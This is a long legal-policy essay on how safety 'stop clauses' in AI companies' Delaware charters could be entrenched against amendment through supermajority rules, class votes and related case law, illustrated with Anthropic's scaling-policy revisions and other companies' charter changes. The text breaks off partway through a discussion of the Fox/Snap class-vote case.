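# Entrenching safety clauses in AI company charters against later amendment

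## Stop clauses and how a Delaware charter is amended

A stop clause is a provision in a company's charter that obliges the company to halt specified AI training or deployment when stated conditions arise. The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, is the document that founders file with a state to create a corporation. Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) gives companies wide freedom to write their own rules into their charters and nearly as much freedom to remove them. Removing a rule ordinarily takes a decision of the directors and a majority vote of the stockholders. Entrenchment means making a charter provision harder to amend or repeal than it would be under this default.

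A charter clause that requires an AI developer to stop is likely to be most expensive when it applies. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a reason to delete the clause once the conditions for stopping look close. It may have a reason earlier if a new investor makes deletion a condition of investing. Whether the clause survives then depends on who must agree to remove it.

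An invented specimen shows the form such a clause could take:

> The Corporation shall not train or deploy any Covered Model while the Independent Evaluator's latest written finding is that the model could cause catastrophic harm and that the Corporation's safeguards would not prevent it. The Corporation may resume only after the Independent Evaluator finds in writing that the safeguards would prevent that harm.

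A real charter would have to define the capitalized terms. It might define a Covered Model by the computing power used to train it, and the Independent Evaluator by naming an outside body and a way of replacing it. These definitions need as much protection as the clause itself. If the company can raise the computing threshold above that of any model it plans to build, it can make the clause ineffective without changing its wording. The specimen also allows training until the evaluator objects, whereas a stricter version would forbid training until the evaluator approves. Nothing in the specimen protects it from amendment.

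### Statute, charter, bylaws and policy

Four layers of rules govern a Delaware corporation. The Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) ranks highest, and a charter term that conflicts with it is void. The charter ranks second, above the bylaws, which set internal rules on matters such as meetings and officers. The policies and resolutions that the board of directors adopts rank lowest.

Only the Delaware legislature can change the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL). A charter amendment ordinarily needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders. Stockholders can amend the bylaws, and so can the directors if the charter gives them that power. A board policy needs only the board's approval. Section 141(a) of the DGCL puts the company's business under the direction of the board except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and a stop clause in the charter uses that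 exception. A board policy does not, because the board adopts it under its ordinary discretion and can withdraw it the same way.

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the first version (September 2023) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The second version (October 2024) kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

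Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, gave up the general commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding set of safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommended safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that developers face a collective action problem. If one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

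Anthropic still has two conditional commitments to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is under control, it will also delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is arguably where a stop clause would constrain a company most.

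Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Little in the company's corporate procedure could have stopped it. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The Trust's consent is not required, and stockholders have no vote on the changes. Anthropic (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July 2026.

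The same discretion allows a board to be more cautious than its policy demands. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) made clear that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it. It did so in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had delayed training its next model for at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the decision as proactive rather than a response to an incident. The pause is evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down without a legal duty. But the people who made that decision could also have chosen a shorter pause or none, and under the specimen clause someone else would decide when to resume.

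### Stock and votes

Amending a charter requires a vote of stockholders, and only outstanding shares, which are those the company has issued and stockholders still hold, can be voted. The charter also sets the number of authorized shares, which is the most the company may issue. If fewer shares are outstanding than authorized, the board can sell new voting shares to make up the difference without amending the charter.

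Section 151(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a corporation divide its stock into classes, and a class into series, each with full, limited or no voting powers and its own preferences and special rights. The charter sets these terms or authorizes the board to set them by resolution. Holders of common stock share whatever is left after everyone with a prior claim has been paid. Preferred stock has some priority over common stock, typically in receiving dividends or in getting money back when the company is sold or closes down. Venture investors usually take preferred stock, with a new series for each round of financing.

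In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Class A and Class N common stock carry identical rights except on voting and conversion. A Class A share has one vote, and a Class N share has none except where the law requires it. When shares carry unequal votes, the DGCL counts a "majority of the stock" by votes rather than by number of shares, so someone with a small economic stake can hold a majority in a vote to amend the charter.

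### The default amendment procedure

Section 242 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a corporation amend its charter "in any and as many respects as may be desired," provided the amended charter contains only what could lawfully appear in an original charter filed on the same day. Deleting a stop clause meets this condition because a charter without one is lawful. The section also lists changes to a company's business, powers and purposes among the amendments it allows.

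Under section 242(b)(1), the directors start the process by adopting a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. They either call a special meeting of stockholders or put the proposal on the agenda of the next annual meeting. Stockholders cannot start the process themselves. Open Casebook's *Introduction to the Law of Corporations* emphasizes that although a charter is not a "forever" contract, nobody can amend it against the will of the board. Directors who want to keep a stop clause can therefore protect it by doing nothing, but only as long as they keep their seats, and in most companies the stockholders who want the amendment also elect the directors.

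The stockholders then vote, and the amendment needs a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, which is harder to reach than a majority of the votes cast. Suppose a company has 100 million outstanding shares with one vote each, and holders of 60 million vote. The amendment needs 50,000,001 votes in favor, or about 83% of the votes cast, because a share that isn't voted has the same effect as a vote against. This gives a stop clause some protection in a listed company with many small, inattentive stockholders, but very little in a private company where a few holders own most of the stock.

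Some amendments also need a majority of a particular class, voting separately. Section 242(b)(2) requires this vote when an amendment would change the number of authorized shares of the class or their par value (a nominal value per share), or would adversely alter the class's powers, preferences or special rights. The specimen clause binds the company and gives no class of stock any powers, preferences or special rights, so deleting it does not appear to require a class vote.

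Stockholders can often act without a meeting. Unless the charter forbids it, Section 228 of the DGCL lets them act by written consent if the signers hold enough votes to pass the measure at a meeting attended by all stockholders. The company must then promptly notify the holders who did not sign, but it does not have to notify them beforehand.

After the amendment receives the required votes, the company files a certificate of amendment with Delaware's Secretary of State. The amendment takes effect on filing or on a later date specified in the certificate. The board can abandon the amendment before then if its original resolution reserved that power. The state does not review whether dropping a safety commitment was wise.

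A private company can do all this in a day. For example, a founder might hold 30% of the votes and two investment funds 11% each. The board adopts its resolution in the morning, the three holders sign a consent with their combined 52% of the votes, and the company files the certificate in the afternoon. The holders of the other 48% learn afterward, from a notice, that the stop clause has been removed.

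The statute has a few exceptions to the stockholder vote requirement, but they are too narrow to apply to a stop clause. For example, a company can change its name without a stockholder vote, and a listed company can change its number of authorized shares by a majority of the votes cast if it still meets its exchange's rule on the minimum number of holders. A wording change that took effect on 1 August 2026 concerns how older charter terms interact with these exceptions and does not change the basic rule.

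A company can also require more than the default majority vote, and section 242(b)(4) then prevents a smaller vote from repealing that higher threshold. Such terms are easiest to add at the start, because section 241 lets the directors, or the incorporators if there are no directors yet, amend the charter by themselves before the corporation has received payment for any stock.

### The public benefit corporation

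Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that people sometimes take for a safeguard of this kind. A PBC is a for-profit Delaware corporation whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose. In its registration statement, Anthropic gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

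A duty to balance is much weaker than a duty to stop. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained PBCs to the Associated Press using the sale of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. A PBC's directors could have weighed the public interest against the price, though they could still have chosen to sell. Other experts in the same report said that Anthropic's structure gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A PBC's board may therefore stop training a dangerous model at a cost to stockholders, or it may conclude that the benefits of continuing are greater.

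The public purpose is an ordinary charter term, and Anthropic has already reworded its own. Willison (2026) compared the company's certificates and found that later versions replaced the 2021 wording, "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", with the long-term benefit of humanity. The change looks harmless, but a harmful one would go through the same kind of procedure. PBC status is no more secure. Until 2020 the DGCL required a two-thirds vote of the outstanding stock to give it up. The legislature then removed that requirement, so the default majority now suffices unless a company's charter requires a larger vote.

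The AI company xAI shows how quietly this can happen. Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", and Nevada law required an annual outside assessment and a public report. xAI gave up the status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, relaying a CNBC report based on state records, places the change during Musk's litigation with OpenAI. xAI seems not to have announced it, and a year later Fortune (2025) still named xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form, so anyone who relied on the status during that year was mistaken. Nevada's rules do differ from Delaware's in detail, and a general public purpose is vaguer than a stop clause.

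### Whether any developer has a stop clause

No AI developer appears to have a stop clause in its charter, though the evidence is better for Anthropic than for the rest. The summary of Anthropic's structure at the front of its registration statement covers the public purpose and the several classes of stock but mentions no duty to halt. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who obtained the company's current and earlier charters from Delaware, is about the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

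Anthropic's other statements are also hard to reconcile with a hidden stop clause. The company has written that it cannot commit to industry-wide safeguards unilaterally, which it could hardly say if its charter already required it to stop without them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei (2026) called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and described Anthropic's own measures as voluntary first steps that the company hopes to formalize over time. He also wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but that is a chief executive's statement of intent, not a charter term. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise concluded that, beyond hosting embedded evaluators, the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

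The main evidence that OpenAI and other developers have no stop clause in their charters is that none is known to have advertised one, which a company with such a clause would have every reason to do. The fights over charters at AI companies have therefore been about governance rights, such as who elects the directors and who must consent to a change of structure. These fights are evidence of how well Delaware's protective devices hold up under pressure from investors, but so far no investor is known to have had a stop clause to remove.

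## Requiring a supermajority vote to remove the clause

The simplest way to entrench a stop clause is to require more votes to remove it than the default majority. Section 102(b)(4) of the DGCL, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, lets a charter require, for any corporate action, the vote of a larger portion of the stock or a larger number of directors than the statute does. Lawyers call this a supermajority requirement, and the section sets no upper limit on the vote a charter may require.

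Section 242(b)(4) of the Delaware Code allows only an 80% vote to alter or repeal an 80% voting requirement. Otherwise, holders of 51% could delete the requirement and then delete the stop clause. The section protects a requirement for extra directors' votes in the same way.

Adopting a supermajority rule is easier than removing one. Section 242 requires only the default majority to add it, so a board and holders of 51% of the votes can adopt a rule that can later be removed only with the agreement of holders of 80%. Founders can therefore add the rule while they still control most of the votes. After that, they need only a blocking minority, which is enough votes to keep the other side from reaching the required percentage, although new share issuances can dilute them below that level too.

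The supermajority rule has to be in the charter. In *Frechter v. Zier*, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, struck down a requirement that appeared only in a bylaw and called for two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock to remove directors (Zeberkiewicz and Norman, 2020).

A charter also cannot take its terms from a private contract. The software company N-able had made several charter provisions "subject to" an agreement with its two largest investors. In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc.*, Laster (2024) held that this did not make the agreement part of the charter. Otherwise, the parties could have changed the charter by amending their agreement, without a vote of the other stockholders.

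A charter term may, however, depend on outside facts. Under Section 102(d), these include a decision by "any person or body", provided the charter clearly explains what follows from it. A stop clause can therefore depend on an evaluator's finding. But the definition of a Covered Model should be in the charter, where the supermajority rule can protect it, not in a policy or contract that the charter mentions.

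### Drafting the requirement

An invented supermajority rule for the specimen clause might read:

> The Corporation shall not amend, alter or repeal the Stop Clause, any definition it uses or this paragraph, or adopt any provision inconsistent with them, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise, without the approval of (a) holders of at least 80% of the voting power of all outstanding stock entitled to vote and (b) at least three-quarters of all directors in office.

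The most important choice is whether to set the threshold as a percentage of the outstanding votes or of the votes cast. If holders of 75% of the votes take part, 80% of the votes cast is 60% of the outstanding votes. Removing the clause still requires the statutory majority of the outstanding stock, because section 102(b)(4) allows a charter to raise the required vote but not to lower it. A votes-cast rule can therefore add little to the statutory requirement when turnout is low.

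The second part of the specimen rule covers the directors, who must propose any amendment. By default, a majority of the directors at a meeting can act for the board if a majority of the whole board attends. On a board of nine, three directors could therefore approve a proposal if only five attended. The specimen rule would require seven of the nine, so three dissenters could block it. They would lose that power if investors enlarged the board to fifteen and filled the six new seats with their nominees, since twelve of fifteen is more than three-quarters. A charter that relies on directors' votes therefore needs to protect the size of the board too. Even then, stockholders could replace the dissenters at the next election.

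The words about inconsistent provisions are meant to prevent a workaround. A majority too small to delete the stop clause might leave it in place and add a sentence elsewhere in the charter allowing the board to train any model it considers important to national security. This would not amend or repeal the clause, but the clause would no longer bind the company when the board used that exception.

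Air Products' attempt to take over its rival, the industrial gas company Airgas, in 2010 shows how such a change can come about indirectly. Airgas's directors served staggered terms, which slowed the takeover, and its charter required a supermajority to change the staggered board. Air Products persuaded stockholders to adopt a bylaw moving the annual meeting to January. The bylaw shortened the sitting directors' terms by eight months with the approval of only 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote, according to the opinion posted by the law firm Potter Anderson. The Delaware Supreme Court struck the bylaw down because it conflicted with the protected terms, even though it did not change their wording.

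A company might also want to let an ordinary majority strengthen the stop clause, for example by lowering the computing threshold, and require a supermajority only for changes that weaken it. That seems sensible, but the charter would have to define "weaken". A company could replace an evaluator to fix a problem or to get a more lenient one, and a vague definition could undo the whole protection.

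### How courts read supermajority rules

A supermajority rule lets a minority of stockholders veto what the majority wants, and Delaware courts enforce one only if its wording is clear and unambiguous. Walsh (1990) set out this test for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Centaur Partners, IV v. National Intergroup, Inc.* There must be "no doubt" that stockholders intended to require the higher vote. If the wording is unclear, majority rule applies.

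Centaur, an investment partnership, and its allies owned 16.53% of National Intergroup, a drug wholesaler with interests in metals. They needed control of its board to sell all or most of the company. National's nine directors served staggered three-year terms, so only a third came up for election each year. Centaur proposed amending the bylaws to expand the board to fifteen seats, which would have let it elect eight directors at the 1990 annual meeting.

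National's charter required 80% of the voting power to amend its article on the board "or any similar provision" in the bylaws. Centaur argued that this phrase was ambiguous and did not cover the bylaw on the number of directors, so the consent of 50.1% of the shares would be enough to amend it. Walsh held that the article and the bylaw were clearly similar, because they dealt with the same subject and imposed the same 80% requirement. Walsh also relied on the materials National sent to stockholders before they adopted both provisions in 1984. In them, National explained that 80% of the outstanding stock would have to approve any change to the new terms in either document, and that one purpose was to discourage hostile takeovers.

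The 80% rule therefore held. But the charter was poorly drafted. It referred to "any similar provision" when it could have named the bylaw, which let Centaur dispute the meaning up to the state's highest court. National was also lucky to have a plain explanation from 1984 on file. When a company adopts a stop clause, it would do well to tell its stockholders in writing exactly which changes will need the higher vote.

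Even a clearly worded supermajority requirement can cover too little. In 2024 the board of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, proposed converting it from a Delaware corporation to a Nevada one. The company's charter required 66⅔% of the voting power to amend or repeal certain articles, or to adopt any charter provision inconsistent with them. Nobody disputed that the new Nevada charter would be inconsistent with some of those articles. But section 266 of the DGCL, which governs conversions, requires only a majority of the outstanding stock, and the chief executive, Jeff Green, controlled about 49% of the votes.

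Fioravanti (2024), in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.*, held that a majority vote was enough to approve a conversion. Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, a company that correctly follows one section of the statute has acted validly, even if another section would have required more for the same result. The charter's 66⅔% rule tracked the language of charter amendments under section 242, but a conversion takes place under section 266. The stockholder argued that the court should look at the substance of the transaction. Fioravanti replied that companies benefit from predictable, formal rules and that drafters already knew how to write a broader term. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court had approved the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" for this purpose.

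The Court of Chancery had reached a similar result in 1999, in a case about the delivery company UPS. According to Fioravanti, UPS's charter required a supermajority of all outstanding stock to amend or delete one of its articles. UPS used a merger to place itself under a new parent company with a different charter. The old charter was technically untouched, so the supermajority rule did not apply.

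These decisions are a serious problem for a stop clause. If its supermajority rule mentions only amendment, repeal and inconsistent provisions, a willing board and a bare majority of the votes could convert the company into a Nevada corporation whose charter has no such clause. The specimen rule names mergers, consolidations and conversions for this reason. It does not mention a sale of the company's models and computers to a new corporation, which would leave the clause in the charter of a company that no longer owned them. Section 102(b)(4) allows a supermajority requirement for "any corporate action", so a charter could require one for such a sale too.

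### Who can remove the clause at each threshold

Suppose founders hold 30% of the outstanding votes, employees 10% and investors 60%. Suppose also that everyone votes, each group votes as a bloc, and the board is willing to propose the amendment.

| Votes required | Who can remove the clause | Who can block its removal |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Investors alone | Investors |
| At least 67% | Investors with either founders or employees | Investors, or founders and employees together |
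| At least 80% | Investors with founders | Investors, or founders alone |
| At least 90% | Investors with founders, with no votes to spare | Investors, or founders alone |

The founders gain the most when the threshold rises from 67% to 80%. At 67%, their 30% is just too small to block removal, so the investors can remove the clause if the employees vote with them. At 80%, the founders can block removal by themselves. Raising the threshold to 90% makes no difference if each group stays united, but a single founder or investor can then save the clause by withholding one vote. If the charter required "more than 90%", some employees would also have to agree.

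Only the last variant protects the clause from founders and investors acting together, and only if the employees oppose removing it. Founders who own 30% of a company stand to gain a great deal if removing the clause lets the company release a model it would otherwise have to shelve. A supermajority rule lets certain people keep the clause but doesn't ensure that they will want to. High thresholds are not unusual among AI developers, and Anthropic has used 75% and 85% in its arrangements for the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

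Turnout affects whether a vote to remove the clause can pass. If the rule requires 80% of the outstanding votes, removal is impossible when holders of only 75% of the votes take part. At 80% turnout the vote would have to be unanimous, and at 90% turnout about 89% of the votes cast would have to be in favor. If the rule requires 80% of the votes cast, low turnout can let the investors remove the clause without other support. Suppose the investors cast all of their votes, which are 60% of the total, and holders of only another 15% vote against them. The investors then have 60 of the 75 percentage points cast, which is exactly 80%.

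The Court of Chancery did a similar calculation in *Chesapeake v. Shore* (2000), a takeover case (reproduced on FindLaw). The board of the packaging company Shorewood had adopted a bylaw that required 66⅔% of the outstanding shares to amend the bylaws. Management controlled nearly 24%. With 90% turnout, all other stockholders together could supply only about 66%, so the bidder, Chesapeake, would find it "mathematically impossible" to win without management's support. The court invalidated the bylaw. A charter rule with the same effect could still be valid, because Shorewood's directors had acted without a stockholder vote, during a takeover fight, to protect their own seats. A supermajority rule is much safer if stockholders approve it before anyone tries to remove the clause than if a board adopts it during such an attempt.

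### When a company cannot repeal its own rule

The drug company AbbVie is an example of how turnout can affect a supermajority vote. Its charter requires the votes of 80% of the outstanding shares to change certain charter and bylaw provisions, mostly about the board and stockholder meetings, or to adopt anything inconsistent with them. According to AbbVie's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), the board wants to replace this requirement with an ordinary majority, and it proposed this to stockholders every year from 2018 to 2025. It tried for a ninth time in May 2026.

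AbbVie's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1,290,990,023 votes for repeal, 14,896,119 against and 3,192,310 abstentions. Support was 98.9% of the votes for or against, but the proposal failed because it did not reach 80% of the outstanding shares. Another 239,399,581 shares were broker non-votes, meaning that their brokers took part in the meeting but could not vote on this proposal without instructions from their clients. Broker non-votes had the same effect as votes against and outnumbered them by about sixteen to one.

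PRI (2023), an investor network, published a stockholder's proposal for ending the deadlock over AbbVie's supermajority rule. According to the stockholder, repeal had 99% support in 2021, but less than 80% of the company's shares typically voted. The stockholder asked AbbVie to hire a firm to gather votes and to adjourn the meeting if it needed time to collect more. Three years later the rule was still in force.

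A private AI developer should not expect the same help from absent voters, because its few large holders can sign a written consent within hours. The AbbVie evidence applies better to a developer that has sold shares to the public, especially if many of those shares carry votes. Even then, AbbVie's board was trying to weaken a rule about governance, and investors with billions of dollars at stake in a stop clause would presumably work harder to find the missing votes.

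Low turnout also obstructs changes that nearly everyone supports. If the evaluator named in a stop clause closed down, or a new training method made the computing threshold meaningless, a listed company with an 80% rule might be unable to update the clause. A charter can reduce this risk by specifying how to replace the evaluator and adjust the threshold, but every such provision could also be used to weaken the clause.

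### Unanimous votes and unamendable clauses

A company that wants more protection than an 80% or 90% vote would give might require every stockholder to agree. The wording of section 102(b)(4) does not rule this out, although one could argue that a "larger portion" of the stock means less than all of it. Until 2022, section 266 of the DGCL itself required the approval of all outstanding shares, voting and nonvoting, before a corporation could convert into another kind of entity. Fioravanti observed that under that rule the section had "no practical utility" for companies with widely held stock.

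If amending a stop clause required a unanimous shareholder vote, the holder of a single share could block a necessary correction by refusing to approve it, demanding money for agreeing, or failing to answer. A competitor could buy that share. A unanimity rule is probably lawful, but in a large company it would work much like a ban on amendment.

A charter could also say that nobody may ever amend the clause, but whether a court would enforce this is unsettled. Section 242(a) lets a corporation amend its charter in any respect it desires. Section 102(b)(1) allows charter provisions that limit the powers of the corporation, its directors and its stockholders, but only if they are not "contrary to the laws of this State". It is difficult to decide which parts of the statute a charter may change.

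Strine (2004) considered that question in *Jones Apparel Group, Inc. v. Maxwell Shoe Company, Inc.*, a takeover dispute. Jones Apparel was trying to buy Maxwell Shoe against the wishes of its board and was asking stockholders to remove the directors by written consent. Maxwell's charter fixed the record date, which determines who may consent, as the day the company received the first signed consent. The board set an earlier date anyway. It argued that the charter could not take away its power to set the date, because section 213(b) of the DGCL gives boards that power and omits the phrase "unless otherwise provided in the certificate of incorporation", which appears in dozens of other sections.

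Strine upheld the charter because, if those words were always necessary, the general freedom in section 102(b)(1) would have no effect. A charter provision is invalid only if it violates a mandatory rule of the statute or the common law, and a court should look carefully at the policy behind the rule before finding a violation. Strine also cited *Stroud v. Grace*, a 1990 decision upholding a charter requirement that 75% of the votes approve any issue of stock.

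This approach leaves some room to defend an unamendable clause, since the lack of an explicit exception in section 242 would not be decisive. But Strine expressly left open whether a charter could take away the board's power to approve charter amendments or mergers, and said that removing either power would intrude far more seriously on directors' core duties than a rule about record dates. He also cited cases in which courts had struck down charter provisions, including one that abolished annual elections and gave all directors three-year terms, and another that allowed only holders of at least 25% of the stock to inspect the company's books.

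A flat ban on amending the clause would probably fail. The power to amend is one of the broadest that the DGCL gives a corporation, and section 242(b)(4) implies that a sufficiently large vote can repeal even an entrenched requirement. In the N-able case, Laster called the amendment procedure mandatory and wrote that parties cannot "create bespoke amendment procedures". That passage was about making amendment easier, which section 102(b)(4) does not allow, so it does not settle whether a charter can make amendment impossible. Still, a court that regards the procedure as mandatory seems unlikely to let a charter abolish it.

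A flat ban on amendment is also risky because, if a court struck it down and the charter contained no alternative, the default majority could remove the stop clause. A 90% requirement would be safer, or at least a ban with a 90% requirement that applies if the ban is invalid. Even a valid ban on amendment might not prevent a merger or conversion, for the reasons the stockholder lost in the Trade Desk case.

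### The legislature's power to change the rules

Delaware can override any of these protections. Section 394 of the Delaware Code, *Reserved power of State to amend or repeal chapter*, lets the state legislature amend or repeal the corporation law "at the pleasure of the General Assembly". It also makes that law and all its amendments part of every Delaware charter. The 1899 corporation act in the Laws of Delaware has almost the same wording. American states began to adopt such clauses after 1819, when the US Supreme Court treated a college's charter as a contract that a state could not rewrite.

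As Strine explained, Section 394 supplies the statutory terms that a charter leaves out, but does not by itself replace different terms that the drafters chose. A change in the law is therefore most dangerous to a company that relied on the statute for its supermajority requirement.

This happened to PBCs. When Delaware created the form in 2013, a company needed a 90% vote to become one. The legislature lowered this to two-thirds in 2015, and the two-thirds rule still appears in Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). In 2020 the legislature repealed both this requirement and the two-thirds vote for giving up PBC status. Stockholders who had counted on the latter lost that protection without being asked, unless their company's charter had its own two-thirds requirement.

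The legislature has sometimes preserved older protections. When it lowered the vote required for a conversion from all shares to a majority in 2022, it also extended existing charter restrictions on mergers to conversions. This rule covers only corporations formed before August 2022, so a newer company has to mention conversions in its charter to restrict them.

Other changes have been less protective. In 2023 the legislature lowered the vote that listed companies need to increase their authorized shares. Tilray, a cannabis company, had an older charter term that referred to a majority of its outstanding shares, and a stockholder argued that the old vote still applied. In *Salama v. Simon* (2024), the Court of Chancery allowed the company to use the new, lower vote. Since August 2026, under section 242(d) of the Delaware Code, a charter provision that merely repeats the older statutory option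 does not keep the higher vote unless it expressly rejects the new rule or requires more than that option did.

These amendments concern the number of authorized shares and would not let anyone delete a stop clause. But they show why a charter should state its own percentage and name the actions it covers, even where the statute already requires the same vote.

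## Separate class votes and how narrowly courts read them

A supermajority rule counts everyone's votes together, so investors who buy enough stock can eventually outvote the people who want to keep a stop clause. In a class vote, the holders of one class of stock vote separately, and the amendment fails unless a majority of that class approves it. A class with 5% of a company's votes could therefore stop an amendment that everyone else supports. Section 242(b)(2) of the DGCL requires class votes on certain amendments, but almost certainly not on the repeal of a general stop clause.

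### What triggers a class vote

Under the Delaware Code, a class of stock votes separately on an amendment that would change the number of its authorized shares or their par value, or would "alter or change the powers, preferences, or special rights" of its shares in a way that affects them adversely. The amendment then needs a majority of that class's outstanding shares as well as the usual majority of all voting stock. Holders get this vote even if the charter makes their stock nonvoting, as Anthropic's does for its Class N shares.

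The rules on authorized shares and par value are easy to apply because the number either changes or stays the same. A charter can opt out of the class vote on authorized shares. If a listed company has not opted out, the class still votes separately, but since 2023 the amendment has needed only more votes for than against within the class, rather than a majority of the class's outstanding shares.

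The latest changes in the law also concern authorized shares. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the Tilray decision, *Salama v. Simon*, in 2025, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, needed two-thirds of each house because the state constitution requires that for amendments to the corporation law. The bill did not change the rule on "powers, preferences, or special rights", which a defender of a stop clause would have to rely on.

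### Why being worse off is not enough

The Delaware Supreme Court decided the leading case on that rule in 1942. W. S. Dickey Clay Manufacturing had preferred stock, Class A stock and common stock. The common stock ranked last and could receive no dividend until the preferred stock had received a full dividend two years running and the company had retired all the Class A stock. In 1939 the directors proposed raising the number of authorized Class A shares from 500,000 to 1,000,000. The company had been paying part of the preferred dividend in Class A stock and had only 77,005 shares left to issue.

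Hartford, an insurance company, owned 35,890 of the 51,806 outstanding common shares, or about 69%, so it could have blocked the amendment if the common stock had voted separately. The company amending its charter instead counted the common and preferred shares together, and the amendment passed by 183,325 votes to 36,890. The Class A holders, who got a separate vote because the number of their shares was changing, approved it almost unanimously.

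Hartford argued that the common stock's position relative to the other classes was itself a special right, since the statute mentioned "relative" rights among the special rights that a company could change. Every new Class A share would put another claim ahead of the common stock. Layton (1942), in *Hartford Accident & Indem. Co. v. W. S. Dickey Clay Mfg. Co*, agreed that the amendment would leave the common stock worse off but held that it needed no class vote. He defined a special right as "some unusual or superior quality not possessed by another class of shares." A share's relative position depends on what other shares exist, and the amendment did not change the rights that the common shares themselves carried. He considered whether stockholders should have a vote whenever their burden increases to be a policy question for the legislature.

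Layton contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company wanted to abolish cumulative voting, which lets a stockholder put all their votes for the board behind one candidate. The holders of 9,970 of the company's 50,000 shares could use it to elect one of five directors. Cumulative voting was a special right of the shares, while ordinary voting, at one vote per share, was a general right.

Chancellor William Allen applied the same reasoning in *Orban v. Field* (1993). *Appellants' Opening Brief* (Lebovitch and Meyer, 2023) describes the facts. Office Mart was in financial distress, and its preferred stockholders wanted to sell it to Staples. They had first claim on the proceeds and would have received all of them. Orban owned 96% of the common stock and could have held up the sale, because the merger agreement required approval by 90% of the common. Office Mart issued new preferred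 stock that later converted into common stock, which reduced Orban's share of the common to less than 10%.

Allen held that the common stockholders had no right to a class vote on the new stock. An amendment triggers a class vote only if it adversely affects the "peculiar legal characteristics" of a class, and the right to vote was not peculiar to the common stock because every class at Office Mart had it. Allen let Orban pursue a claim that the directors had breached their duties, in part by acting for an improper purpose. But a lawsuit is much weaker protection than a vote, because the stockholder has to prove misconduct, often after the deal has closed.

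Under these cases, a company could weaken a stop clause well before anyone proposes to repeal it. It could create a new class with ten votes per share and sell it to investors who dislike the clause. The existing holders would lose much of their influence without getting a class vote.

### The Fox and Snap case

In both cases, the stockholders complained about their position relative to other stock. It was less clear what would happen if an amendment took something away from the shares themselves. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that question in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (Seitz, 2024).

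In 2022 the legislature allowed companies to shield their officers from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, which covers careless decisions but not disloyal ones. Fox and Snap amended their charters to do this. Public investors held nonvoting Class A stock in both companies, and neither company asked them to vote. At Snap, the two founders controlled 99.5% of the votes and approved the amendment by written consent. At Fox, only the Class B stock voted, and the Murdoch family held about 43% of it. The founders and two of the Murdochs were also officers, so the amendments protected them personally.

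The Class A holders argued from the plain meaning of the statute. A share gives its owner three fundamental powers: to vote, to sell and to sue. Section 242(b)(2) refers to "powers" without limiting the word to unusual ones, dictionaries define a power as an ability to act, and other sections of the DGCL call the ability to sue a power. The amendments took away part of that power, so the holders argued that Class A should have had a vote.

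They also argued that the companies' interpretation would make the outcome depend on accidents of drafting. Fox and Snap contended that a class vote protects only rights stated in the charter. Under that interpretation, a company that wanted to strip a class of its votes would need the class's approval if the charter gave each share one vote. It would not need approval if the shares had one vote each only by default under the DGCL, even though the class would lose the same thing.

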